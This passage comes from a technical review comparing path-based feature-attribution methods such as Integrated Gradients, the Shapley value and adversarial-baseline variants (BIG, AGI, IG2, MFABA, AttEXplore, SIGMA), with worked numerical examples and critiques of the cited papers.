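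On this path, features move together exactly when they travel the same distance. For $f=ab$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,\tfrac12)$, the path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. Both methods satisfy the symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a positive argument for another path.

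A more serious alternative to the straight line is to average the attributions over all paths that change one feature at a time. This average is the Shapley value, which many explanation tools approximate, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it satisfies all their axioms. In the running example, the two such paths give $(2,5)$ and $(6,1)$, which average to $(4,3)$, the same as the straight line. Ward and colleagues proved that the Shapley value and the straight-line method agree whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions and products of two features.

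For other models, the straight line and the Shapley value give different attributions. Take $\min(a,b)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The straight line gives the whole output of 1 to $a$, because $a$ is smaller than $b$ all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their main objection to the Shapley value is practical, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible pixel orders, and even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network.

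### Changes of unit and other added axioms

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap in the symmetry argument with affine scale invariance. This axiom says that converting a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or making any other change of unit that only stretches, shifts or flips its scale, must not change the attributions. Paths between different endpoints must therefore all have the same shape. If every feature that changes is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these features all start and end at the same values, so symmetry requires them to advance together. Converting back to the original units gives the straight line. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms.

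Whether a path is straight still depends on the units if the conversion between them is nonlinear. Suppose we record $a$ in the running example as its square root. A straight line in the new units follows the curve $b=\sqrt a$ in the old ones, and the attributions become 4.67 and 2.33 instead of 4 and 3, although the model and input are the same. The choice between income and its logarithm raises this problem in practice. As Ward and colleagues note, the Shapley value does not change under such a conversion, because it uses only the baseline and input values of each feature.

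Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise Integrated Gradients without assuming a single path. One of their conditions, proportionality, requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, as in the saturating network of Shrikumar and colleagues. A joint investment similarly pays each investor in proportion to the money they put in. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity together. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for investors than for the inputs of a network.

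Symmetric monotonicity is an axiom about the credit a feature gets per unit of change. If one model responds to feature $i$ no more strongly than another model responds to feature $j$, everywhere between baseline and input, then $i$ must get no more credit per unit in the first model than $j$ gets in the second. A feature that does not change must get no credit. For smooth models, this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together single out Integrated Gradients.

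The last characterisation starts from products of powers, such as $a^{100}b$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$, the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value splits this equally between $a$ and $b$, whereas Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, giving $a$ a share of 100/101. Integrated Gradients is the only method that splits all such products by their exponents and whose attributions for polynomials converge to those for a smooth model as the polynomials approximate the model more closely.

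A user who finds it absurd to split $a^{100}b$ equally between $a$ and $b$ has a reason to prefer the straight line to the Shapley value. Someone who thinks both factors are equally indispensable can reject the exponent rule and the uniqueness result that depends on it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, since no cost-sharing rule has all the properties economists would like. They treat their axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

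### Rotating the coordinates

*Interpretability*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, derives the straight-line path from a requirement about coordinates. It covers attribution inside a network, where the "features" are the activations of one layer and the output is an activation in a later layer. A layer's activations form a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is largely arbitrary. If we rotate the axes until one of them points along the activation vector, the other components become zero, and Apollo Research requires that the axis along the vector gets all the credit.

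With the baseline at the origin, a straight path stays on the activation's axis, so it meets the requirement. A curved path leaves the axis and returns, and the direction at right angles can receive credit along the way. For example, suppose the function is $3a^2b-3ab^2$ and the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ moves $a$ first, then $b$. On the rotated axes, the direction of the activation gets 1.5 and the direction at right angles gets $-1.5$, even though the activation has no component in that second direction at either end. This is the same fault that ruled out non-monotone paths for ordinary features. In effect, the requirement extends monotonicity to every rotation of the axes, and only the straight line satisfies it.

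The argument depends on rotations being meaningless relabellings. This is plausible for many hidden layers, but a rotation that mixes a patient's age with their blood pressure produces quantities that nobody measured, and there is no obvious reason why the assignment of credit should take them into account. Apollo Research's post also starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs non-decreasing positivity or an equivalent assumption to exclude non-monotone paths.

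One commenter on the post rejects completeness, arguing that no sensible method can satisfy it, and sees no reason to care about derivatives at the baseline. A defender replies that attributions need some such bound to count as attributions. If the commenter is right, the uniqueness results lose their justification, because they all assume or imply completeness. Apollo Research also gives up completeness in the post when it combines attributions from many inputs into a root mean square, because the combined figures no longer add up to the output.

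### Closeness to the data

The straight line can also be defended empirically, because it stays closer to the inputs the model was trained on. In the toy experiments of Ward and colleagues, its attributions stayed relatively stable, while the average over paths that change one feature at a time shifted to favour one feature by up to 6 to 1. The shift began with only 25 extra training points. At that stage, they argue, the averaged attributions are especially sensitive to where those few points fall. They also suspect that the near-equal credit before any points were added was partly luck, because decision trees extrapolate cautiously and a smoother model might have behaved wildly in the corners without training points.

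But Ward and colleagues labelled the extra points according to the true class probabilities, so the points were not noise, and the model's predictions away from the clusters became more accurate as they accumulated. The ratio of 6 reflects a real asymmetry in that region, and the straight line gave stable results because it hardly went there. Whether that stability is desirable depends on the question. When features are either present or absent, such as players in a team, a halfway value is meaningless, and Ward and colleagues prefer paths that change one feature at a time. They also suggest estimating the probability of each transition between states and following the most probable path.

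Their straight lines ran between pairs of real data points, an advantage that most image explanations lack. A line from a black image starts far from any ordinary photograph. Among all possible combinations of pixel values, realistic images occupy only a thin, curved region called the data manifold. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) approximates this region with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. The method's path is a geodesic, the shortest route within the region.

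The classifier's score rose gradually along the geodesic, where the key features of the image appeared late, but saturated early along the straight line from black. The geodesic also produced less noisy maps that agreed better with what people see in the picture, although this does not show that the classifier used those pixels. The two paths may also have started from different baselines, because the autoencoder cannot reproduce a purely black or white image.

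Another drawback of a path through realistic images is that it need not be monotone, since a pixel may darken and then brighten again as one image turns into the next. Its credits can therefore fall outside the attribution range. The geodesic at least does not depend on the classifier, but MA-GIG, a guided successor, also uses the classifier's gradients to choose the path.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and Akata (2022) measured how well attributions line up with the directions in which an image can change while remaining realistic. Across datasets that included handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, Integrated Gradients tended to line up better than the plain gradient, and better-aligned maps tended to look more structured. This seems to favour the standard method, but its straight-line path cannot be the whole explanation, because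 Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient at the input and uses no path, also tended to line up better than the plain gradient.

For language models, the start of the line may make the attributions worse. These models represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and a path from all-zero vectors passes through points that correspond to no token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens of 1,000 passages by attribution, for each of two tasks and six models. They replaced the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent with zeros and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means the model relied more on the top-ranked tokens.

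Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than Input × Gradient in six of the twelve combinations and clearly better in one. In the other five, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. The largest gap was for Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, on predicting the last word of a story, where the average fall was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 1.56 for Input × Gradient. Liu and colleagues think this is partly due to attention sinks. These tokens draw a large share of a model's attention whatever they contain, and they distort the gradients near the zero end of the path.

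The size of the problem is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros, the gap for Gemma-3 1B and the one clear win for Integrated Gradients both disappeared. For the two Llama models, Integrated Gradients was still behind on both tasks. Liu and colleagues also used only 20 points on the path, the low end of the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues give, so a coarse sum may account for part of the shortfall.

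### Paths that depend on the model, and the choice of baseline

The axioms make a case for the straight line among paths that the user fixes without looking at the model. Linearity rules out most alternatives that do look. Suppose we always move the feature with the smaller partial derivative first, as Guided Integrated Gradients does in a more elaborate form. On the unit square, this rule gives the following results:

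| Model | Feature that moves first | Credit of $a$ | Credit of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=2a+b+4ab$ | $b$ | 6 | 1 |
| $g=a+3b+4ab$ | $a$ | 1 | 7 |
| $f+g=3a+4b+8ab$ | $a$ | 3 | 12 |

By linearity, the attributions for $f+g$ should be $(7,8)$. Linearity matters to someone who explains an average of several models by averaging their attributions. Someone explaining a single network may accept losing it to avoid regions where the gradients are erratic. Sarpong and Commey add that Guided Integrated Gradients also loses the symmetry property. Completeness still holds, and if the searched path is monotone, its credits stay within the attribution range. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that the straight line isn't guaranteed to be faithful either, so experiments are needed to test whether a path reflects what drives the model.

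The axioms also take the baseline as given. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets no credit on any monotone path. This is a problem if the model recognises a blackbird by its black feathers, an example Lundstrom and colleagues mention. Apollo Research considered two baselines for hidden layers, zero and the average activation over the training data. The average activation of a layer is usually not what the network computes from the previous layer's average activation. Zero can have the same problem, because a sigmoid unit turns an input of 0 into ½. In either case, the attributions to one layer do not add up to the next layer's activations measured from its own baseline, and Apollo Research has no principled way to choose between the two.

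## What happens when the baseline is an adversarial example?

Pixels that match a fixed baseline receive no attribution, whether the baseline is black, white or any other image. Two methods from 2021 instead use an adversarial example of the explained image as the baseline, so it depends on both the image and the model. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) introduced Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), which keeps the straight-line path. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) introduced Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which integrates along the path of the attack.

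### Boundary-based Integrated Gradients

A classifier divides the input space into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries where two classes tie for the highest score. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every input, so a gradient taken anywhere describes the boundary correctly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its boundary consists of many flat segments. The gradient at the input describes the piece that contains the input, but the nearest boundary segment may lie in another piece with a different gradient.

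Wang and colleagues' Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) starts from the decision boundary, using the adversarial example $x'$ nearest to the input image $x$ as the baseline. Every point closer to $x$ than $x'$ therefore has the same label as $x$. BIG explains the predicted class's raw score, before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a piecewise linear network, the gradient is constant within each piece, so the integral is an average of the gradients of the pieces that the line from $x'$ to $x$ crosses, weighted by the length of line in each. Starting at the boundary instead of a black image keeps pieces far from $x$ out of this average.

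Finding the exact nearest point is too hard with a large network, so Wang and colleagues run three standard attacks and keep the closest adversarial example. For a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the search ended at an average distance of 0.548 from the ImageNet photographs. If the images have 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that is about a third of one 8-bit brightness level per colour value. But the attacks succeeded for only 72.1 per cent of the images. When all three fail, the code uses the last point of the first attack, so for more than a quarter of the photographs the baseline still had the original label.

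### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan and colleagues treat a classification as a set of contrasts. A network that labels a picture "koala" also distinguishes it from a polecat, a roll of toilet tissue and every other class. AGI explains one contrast at a time. Let $f^t$ be the probability of the true class and $f^i$ that of a false class. Starting from the image, the algorithm repeats these steps:

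1. Compute the gradients of $f^i$ and $f^t$ at the current image.
2. Set $d=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f^i)$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, in the direction that raises the false class.
3. Add $-\dfrac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\,d_j$ to the credit of each pixel $j$.
4. Add $d$ to the image, and stop if the false class now has the highest probability or the number of steps has reached a limit.

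Step 3 has a minus sign because the search runs from the image to the adversarial example, while a path method integrates from the baseline to the image. AGI then repeats the procedure for other false classes and adds up the results. ImageNet has 999 false classes for each photograph, so Pan and colleagues sample 20 at random. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and give 20 as an example step limit.

With only two classes, AGI cannot produce a negative attribution. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are opposites, and step 3 adds $\varepsilon\,|\partial f^t/\partial x_j|$, which is never negative. With more classes, a step gives a pixel negative attribution only if the same change to that pixel raises the probabilities of both the true class and the chosen false class.

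Pan and colleagues connect their sum over false classes to ordinary Integrated Gradients through a property of probabilities. Since the probabilities of all classes always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero, and therefore

$$\nabla f^t(x)=-\sum_{i\neq t}\nabla f^i(x).$$

At any single point, the gradient of the true class's probability is the negative of the sum of the gradients of the false classes' probabilities. Based on this identity, the AGI paper explicitly assumes that the sum of all the AGI maps is equivalent to Integrated Gradients, up to a sign. The identity does not prove this, because each false class has its own path, and gradients from different points on different paths need not cancel. AGI also multiplies the true-class gradient by the direction of the false-class gradient, whereas the identity only adds gradients.

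Completeness implies that the two maps cannot be equal. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.95. When an attack reaches its target, the target class has the highest probability, so the true class has at most ½. If the steps are small enough for the sum to match the integral, the credits for that contrast add up to at least 0.45. Twenty successful contrasts therefore add up to at least 9, but Integrated Gradients applied to a probability cannot add up to more than 1. The two maps might still highlight similar pixels, which would need to be tested experimentally.

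AGI samples classes on the assumption that contrasts overlap, so that the pixels that distinguish a Labrador from a cat also distinguish a shepherd dog from a cat. In Pan and colleagues' examples, the maps became clearer as the number of classes increased to about ten, then changed little. Individual contrasts can still differ. For an image of a koala, AGI highlighted only the animal when the contrast was toilet tissue, but also highlighted the tree trunk when it was a polecat. They suggest this is because koalas live in trees and polecats do not.

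Pan and colleagues justify the curved path with an argument about the activations of the network's penultimate layer, which they call the feature space. The last layer is usually linear, so its gradient $w$ with respect to those activations is constant, and steepest descent on the activations follows a straight line. They conclude that steepest descent on the pixels traces the same line, but in general it does not. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels, a small step along the pixel gradient $J^{\top}w$ moves the activations in the direction $JJ^{\top}w$, which usually differs from $w$ and changes as $J$ changes. The algorithm's use of signs alters the direction again.

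The AGI paper includes one comparison that separates the effect of the path from that of the baseline. It kept AGI's adversarial examples but integrated along straight lines, and the high attributions became more scattered. The curved path therefore contributed to AGI's more compact maps, at least in the examples shown. All the maps show variation only in the top fifth of attributions, because every value below the 80th percentile was raised to that percentile before display.

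### A linear model with four baselines

A linear model makes it possible to study the baseline alone, because no choice of path can change its attributions. Suppose a lender scores loan applications by

$$f(a,b)=3a-b,$$

where $a$ is income and $b$ is debt, in suitable units, and approves an application when the score is positive. An applicant at $(1,1)$ has a score of 2.

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives 3 to income and $-1$ to debt. BIG uses the nearest point on the boundary $3a=b$ as its baseline. The shortest path to the boundary runs opposite the gradient $(3,-1)$. Subtracting $t(3,-1)$ from the input changes the score to $2-10t$, which is zero at $t=0.2$, so the baseline is $(0.4,1.2)$. From there to the input, income rises by 0.6 and debt falls by 0.2, so the credits are $3\times0.6=1.8$ for income and $-1\times(-0.2)=0.2$ for debt.

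AGI's signed steps lower income and raise debt by equal amounts. After each has changed by $s$, the score is $2-4s$, which reaches zero at $s=0.5$. The baseline is then $(0.5,1.5)$, and the credits are 1.5 for income and 0.5 for debt. These figures use the raw score and assume steps small enough to stop at the boundary. With steps of 0.05, the eleventh step crosses it, and the credits become 1.65 and 0.55.

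| Baseline | Position | Credit of income | Credit of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| nearest boundary point in a straight line (BIG) | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| end of small signed steps (AGI) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| boundary point with the smallest sum of changes | (0.33, 1) | 2 | 0 |

All four baselines have a score of 0, so the credits add up to 2 in every row. Debt's credit became positive only because of the choice of baseline. The last row uses a third measure of distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the features. By that measure, the smallest change that brings the score to 0 affects only income, so debt gets no credit.

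For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and a boundary at zero, BIG gives feature $i$ the share $w_i^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ of the score, and AGI gives it $|w_i|/\sum_j |w_j|$. These shares are never negative and don't depend on the feature's value. For example, if a model scores applicants as $3 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$, an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 4 scores 2. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes 6 to income and $-4$ to debt, while BIG attributes 1.8 and 0.2. Because the shares don't depend on feature values, BIG and AGI can also give credit to a black pixel, whose value is zero.

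BIG also depends on the units. If the lender records debt in units a tenth as large, the applicant's debt becomes 10 and its coefficient $-0.1$. The nearest boundary point then has almost the same debt as the applicant, and the credits become about 1.998 and 0.002. Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance when the user converts the baseline together with the input, but BIG's search finds a different baseline in the new units. This matters little for images, because their pixels share a unit, but it matters a lot for tables that mix different kinds of quantities.

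### What would undo the decision

The first row of the table compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no debt. Relative to that baseline, debt lowered the score by 1. The second row compares the applicant with the nearest applicant the lender would reject. That person has less income and a debt of 1.2, so the applicant's lower debt of 1 accounts for 0.2 of the margin. Both attributions are correct, but a loan officer would be wrong to read the positive attribution in the second row as meaning that debt helped the applicant.

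An adversarial baseline is therefore suited to asking what would reverse a model's decision. Wang and colleagues ask this deliberately, to identify the features that keep an input on its side of the decision boundary. Pan and colleagues do the same when they explain how a model discriminates between classes rather than how it classifies an input. This kind of answer is useful to a patient asking which test results would have changed a diagnosis, but a developer asking what a network responded to in a picture may want the older comparison with a baseline that represents the absence of signal.

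The change of sign also appears in attributions for photographs. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the total size of the attributions inside the rectangle marking the labelled object was positive. For a standard ResNet-50, the figure was 0.51 with Integrated Gradients, 0.58 with AGI and 0.87 with BIG. They treated a higher figure as a sign of quality, assuming that everything in the rectangle supports the label, but they concede that the boundary baseline itself may explain BIG's high figure. That possibility matters because, in the linear example, the baseline turned a negative credit positive without any gain in accuracy.

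BIG has better support from a photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which the network labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline credited the white dog's body and gave the black dog a mixture of positive and negative attributions. BIG gave most of the credit to the black dog. When Wang and colleagues removed the black dog from the picture, the label changed to "English foxhound", but it stayed the same when they removed the white one. This tests what changes the decision, which is the question BIG is meant to answer, but it is a single photograph.

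### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in the training data to teach a network to keep its label under small deliberate changes to the input. Researchers had noticed that attribution maps of such networks look cleaner, which Wang and colleagues explain by the shape of the decision boundaries. If the gradient around an input $x$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradients at $x$ and at the nearest boundary point $x'$ differ by at most $\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert$, so they are similar when $\lambda$ is small.

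They measured the Euclidean distance between each ordinary map and its boundary-based counterpart for 1,500 ImageNet photographs and four versions of ResNet-50. The figures are average distances, so smaller numbers mean closer agreement.

| Training | Gradient at input and at boundary | Integrated Gradients and BIG | Integrated Gradients and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
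| adversarial, total (Euclidean) change up to 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| adversarial, change per pixel up to 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| adversarial, change per pixel up to 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

The gap between Integrated Gradients and BIG was 10 to 25 times smaller in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard network. Adversarial training also moved the boundary farther away. In the network with the smallest gap, the average distance to the boundary was 2.617, nearly five times that of the standard network, so a shorter distance cannot explain the smaller gap.

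However, these distances do not show how much closer the maps' patterns became, because Euclidean distance also shrinks when both maps contain smaller numbers, and networks trained to resist small changes tend to have smaller gradients. Measuring the angle between the maps would have avoided this problem. Similar gradients also do not guarantee similar attributions. The lender's model has the same gradient everywhere, yet the attributions $(3,-1)$ and $(1.8,0.2)$ are 1.7 apart, because Integrated Gradients multiplies that gradient by the change in each feature from the baseline, and the two baselines give different changes.

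Wang and colleagues conclude from the table that adversarial training would make the boundary search unnecessary, because ordinary Integrated Gradients would then give practically the same explanation. This would help a developer who can still choose how to train the network. For a standard network already in use, the gap of 17.07 means the choice of baseline still matters.

### The artefact objection

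Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a good baseline needs more than a near-zero score. In their example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that altered picture is used as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph may contain artefacts of it. They wanted the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input.

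BIG and AGI alter the explained photograph itself, so they do not bring in a second object like the microscope, but the alteration still affects the result. If $\delta=x'-x$ is the change made by the attack, BIG's credit for pixel $i$ is $-\delta_i$ times the average gradient on the line. A pixel that the attack did not change therefore gets no credit, however steep the gradient. This is why debt loses its credit in the last row of the lender's table.

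Pan and colleagues reply that requiring a baseline to represent the absence of signal does not determine which baseline to use. A black image and an image of random noise both convey no signal, and they see no rigorous reason to prefer one. Black also fails for dark objects. In their photograph of an Indian elephant, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline left out the animal's shaded body, while AGI highlighted it. They argue that an adversarial example is clearly defined as the closest changed input that the network assigns to the target class. But their algorithm uses the point where its signed steps end, which depends on the step size and the step limit, rather than searching for the closest such input.

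Wang and colleagues answer differently. They hold that an explanation of a classification should describe nearby boundaries, and on that view the user wants traces of the boundary in the map. They also show that changing the baseline from black to white moves credit between a dog and its background, and BIG doesn't leave the choice of baseline to the user. This is a good answer to the objection if the user wants to know what would undo the decision and the search really finds the nearest boundary, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what the network responded to in the elephant photograph.

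Even a perfect search may find two equally near boundary points, which makes the choice of baseline arbitrary. Suppose a model's score is $\min(a,b)-0.5$, with the decision boundary at zero, and the input is $(1,1)$. The nearest boundary points are $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0.5)$. Starting from the first gives attributions of $(0.5,0)$, and starting from the second gives $(0,0.5)$. One feature gets all the credit, even though the two are interchangeable and have equal values. This does not formally break the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit only if the baseline values are equal too, but it means that BIG can satisfy the axiom and still give the user an unequal explanation.

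AGI gives two features equal credit if they start with equal values and swapping them changes none of the class probabilities. Their gradients are then equal at every step, so the signed steps move them together. The credits can differ only if the true-class probability is symmetric in the two features and the false-class probability is not. Wang and colleagues say that AGI fails the symmetry axiom because its path is curved, but the uniqueness theorem behind this claim concerns a path fixed in advance, and AGI finds a new path for each model.

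### Matching the representation of another image

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object that an ordinary attack usually ends at an unrealistic image, unlike anything in the training data. Their method, IG2, starts with a real example from another class, the reference $x^r$, and uses the network's internal representation $\tilde f$, normally the activations of the penultimate layer. It changes the explained image by gradient descent to reduce the distance

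$$\lVert \tilde f(x+\delta)-\tilde f(x^r)\rVert^2 .$$

The end of the descent is the baseline, and the trail is the path. The reference itself does not lie on the path.

Each step on the path is proportional to the gradient of this distance, and a path method multiplies each step by the gradient of the class score. A pixel's credit is therefore a sum of products of these two gradients, up to a normalising factor, which explains the name. A pixel gets substantial credit when the class score is sensitive to it and changing it would bring the model's internal representation of the image closer to that of the reference.

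For the lender's model, we can use the score as the representation. Descent with Euclidean normalisation then moves in the same direction as BIG and stops when the applicant's score equals the reference's. If the reference scores 0, this gives the same credits as BIG, 1.8 and 0.2. If it scores $-2$, the path continues past the boundary and both credits double, to 3.6 and 0.4.

Zhuo and Ge use the function $\max(a,b-1)$ at $(3,3)$, with a reference of $(0,0)$, to show how IG2 can differ from Integrated Gradients. On the straight line from the reference, $a$ is always larger than $b-1$, so Integrated Gradients gives all 3 units to $a$. IG2's path descends from $(3,3)$, first lowering $a$ until the two terms tie at $(2,3)$, then lowering both features until it reaches $(0,1)$, so $b$ also gets credit. The exact share $b$ gets depends on how the software handles the tie, where the function has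 no unique gradient.

The choice of reference visibly changes the explanation of a handwritten digit. Zhuo and Ge explain a 5 by comparing it with a 3, a 6 and a 9, and IG2 highlights the places where the 5 would need different strokes. When they shift a 1 across the picture and compare it with a 7, the highlighted area moves with the 1. Integrated Gradients with the 7 as its baseline subtracts one picture from the other pixel by pixel, so its map depends less on the position of the 1.

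IG2 again requires the user to choose a reference and a layer, and a different choice can produce a different map. Zhuo and Ge claim that their baseline stays close to realistic images of the other class, but the quantity they minimise does not measure realism. An unrealistic image can have nearly the same internal activations as a real one, and the descent procedure comes from adversarial attacks. They present IG2 as the first path method in which both the path and the baseline depend on the model. AGI already had both properties, but their overview of path methods omits AGI and BIG.

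### Attacks without a target class

AGI has to reach a particular false class, which may not be the one nearest to the image. Its path from "koala" to "toilet tissue" may pass through several other labels, and AGI keeps adding to the attribution after the label has changed from "koala". *MFABA* (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by accepting any false class. It raises the loss of the true class and stops when the label first changes, typically after 3 to 10 steps.

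MFABA also improves the sum. If $x_0,\dots,x_n$ are the points of the ascent and $L$ is the loss, it computes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac12\left(\frac{\partial L(x_j)}{\partial x^i}+\frac{\partial L(x_{j+1})}{\partial x^i}\right)\left(x^i_{j+1}-x^i_j\right)$$

for pixel $i$, and the code reverses the sign. Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a second-order approximation of the loss. It is also the trapezoid rule, which uses the average of the gradients at the two ends of each step. For the earlier function $2a+b+4ab$, the gradients at the two ends of the line are $(2,1)$ and $(6,5)$. Their average is $(4,3)$, so a single step already gives the exact Integrated Gradients result. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, averaging the gradients reduced the reported error in the total from 0.102 to 0.042.

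The "smooth" version moves every pixel equally far, as AGI does, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves as far as one with 0.71. The "sharp" version moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. In the lender's model, the smooth version divides the credit between income and debt 3 to 1, as AGI does, and the sharp version divides it 9 to 1, as BIG does. The user no longer has to pick a baseline, but has to choose a setting for the attack instead.

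Zhu and colleagues point out a further problem with methods like BIG that explain the raw score of a class. In their example, an attack changes the scores of three classes from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The label changes from the third class to the second, even though the third class's score rises. By completeness, the attributions for the original label must add up to $-0.05$. MFABA therefore uses softmax probabilities. The third class's probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338, so the total is positive, as expected.

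### Attacks that transfer to other networks

A search near the boundary works in a region with few training examples, so the boundary's exact position there may be an accident of training. In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the influence of that position with transferable attacks. Attackers use these when they cannot inspect the target network. They construct the adversarial example on a substitute network and hope it will deceive the target too. The reasoning is that a change that works on many networks depends less on the peculiarities of one boundary.

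At each step, AttEXplore makes 20 altered copies of the current image. For each copy, it adds random noise, splits the image into spatial frequencies (coarse and fine patterns of brightness), multiplies them by random factors and converts the result back into an image. It then averages the gradients of the loss over the copies. The sign of this average determines the next step, and the average replaces the gradient at the current image when the method computes the attributions. Because most of the gradients come from images that are not on the path, the attributions need not add up to the change in the network's loss.

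Zhu and colleagues call this exploring the model's parameters, although the parameters never change. They justify the name with a linear model that has weights $(1,2)$ and input $(3,4)$. Setting either the first weight or the first input to zero lowers the output from 11 to 8. The two changes are exactly equivalent in this model, but most weights in a deep network act on internal activations, so changing the pixels can't replace changing those weights independently.

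*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same framework but replaces the frequency method with other attacks. The final version, AttEXplore++, uses one of two attacks, depending on the network. One of them uses Integrated Gradients to help choose its direction, so an explanation method guides the attack used to produce the explanation.

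The paper's own comparison suggests that adversarial baselines leave some ambiguity in the choice of reference, although the paper argues that they remove it. Swapping the attack changed one benchmark score for the Inception-v3 network from 0.40 to 0.53. Average scores barely changed across three random seeds, but individual pixels could still gain or lose credit between runs.

### Random exploration of falling confidence

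The Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution (SIGMA), from 2026, needs neither a target class nor a reference. Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, find the path by random trials. At each step they draw a pattern $\Delta$ that contains $+1$ or $-1$ for every pixel, and compare the network's confidence in the original label when they add a small multiple $c$ of the pattern and when they subtract it. The estimated slope is

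$$\frac{f(x+c\Delta)-f(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta ,$$

and the image moves in the opposite direction. The process stops when confidence falls below 1 per cent, and SIGMA averages the maps from seven such paths.

For a photograph of a goldfish, the seven paths ended at images that people could still recognise as a goldfish but the network labelled as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. In the network's internal representation, these images lay outside the groups formed by real examples of those classes. SIGMA's paths therefore also end at adversarial examples, though Henry and colleagues describe the method as baseline-free.

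That description is accurate in one respect, because the distance each pixel travels plays no part in its credit. At step $k$, SIGMA computes the ordinary gradient $g_k$ and rescales it so that its entries add up to the loss of confidence in that step:

$$\text{credit}_i=\sum_k g_{k,i}\,\frac{f(x_{k-1})-f(x_k)}{\sum_j g_{k,j}} .$$

Completeness then holds by construction. But SIGMA multiplies all the derivatives in a step by the same number, whereas a path method multiplies each partial derivative by the change in its own feature. In the lender's model, a fall in the raw score from 2 to 0 gives credits of 3 and $-1$. Debt again gets the negative credit, even though the path ends at the boundary, and any other path with the same fall in score would give the same credits.

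The rescaling can also reverse signs. Consider the score $a-3b$ at the input $(5,1)$, which is again 2. The gradient is $(1,-3)$, whose entries sum to $-2$. When the score falls to 0, SIGMA multiplies the gradient by $2/(-2)=-1$ and assigns $-1$ to $a$ and 3 to $b$, although $a$ raises the score and $b$ lowers it. The credits still sum to 2, so a completeness check would not reveal the error. If the gradient's entries sum to zero, the formula is undefined. In an image, many positive and negative gradients partly cancel, so their sum may also be close to zero.

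Because the paths are random, Henry and colleagues can compute a standard error for each pixel, which is the standard deviation of its credit across the paths divided by the square root of the number of paths. They offer it as a measure of how reliable the map is, but it measures how precisely they have estimated the average credit, not how much the paths disagree. Adding paths to go from 20 to 2,000 cuts the standard error to about a tenth even if individual paths disagree as much as before, while the attribution range over those paths stays the same or widens.

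## What happens when the endpoints are fixed and the path is searched?

Guided Integrated Gradients and SAMP (Salient Manipulation Path) keep the user's endpoints and search only for the path, so any difference from the standard map is due to the path. Their criteria are nearly opposite. Guided Integrated Gradients searches for a path with the smallest total absolute credit, while SAMP searches for one that concentrates the credit on a few features.

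### Large gradients that do not point along the path

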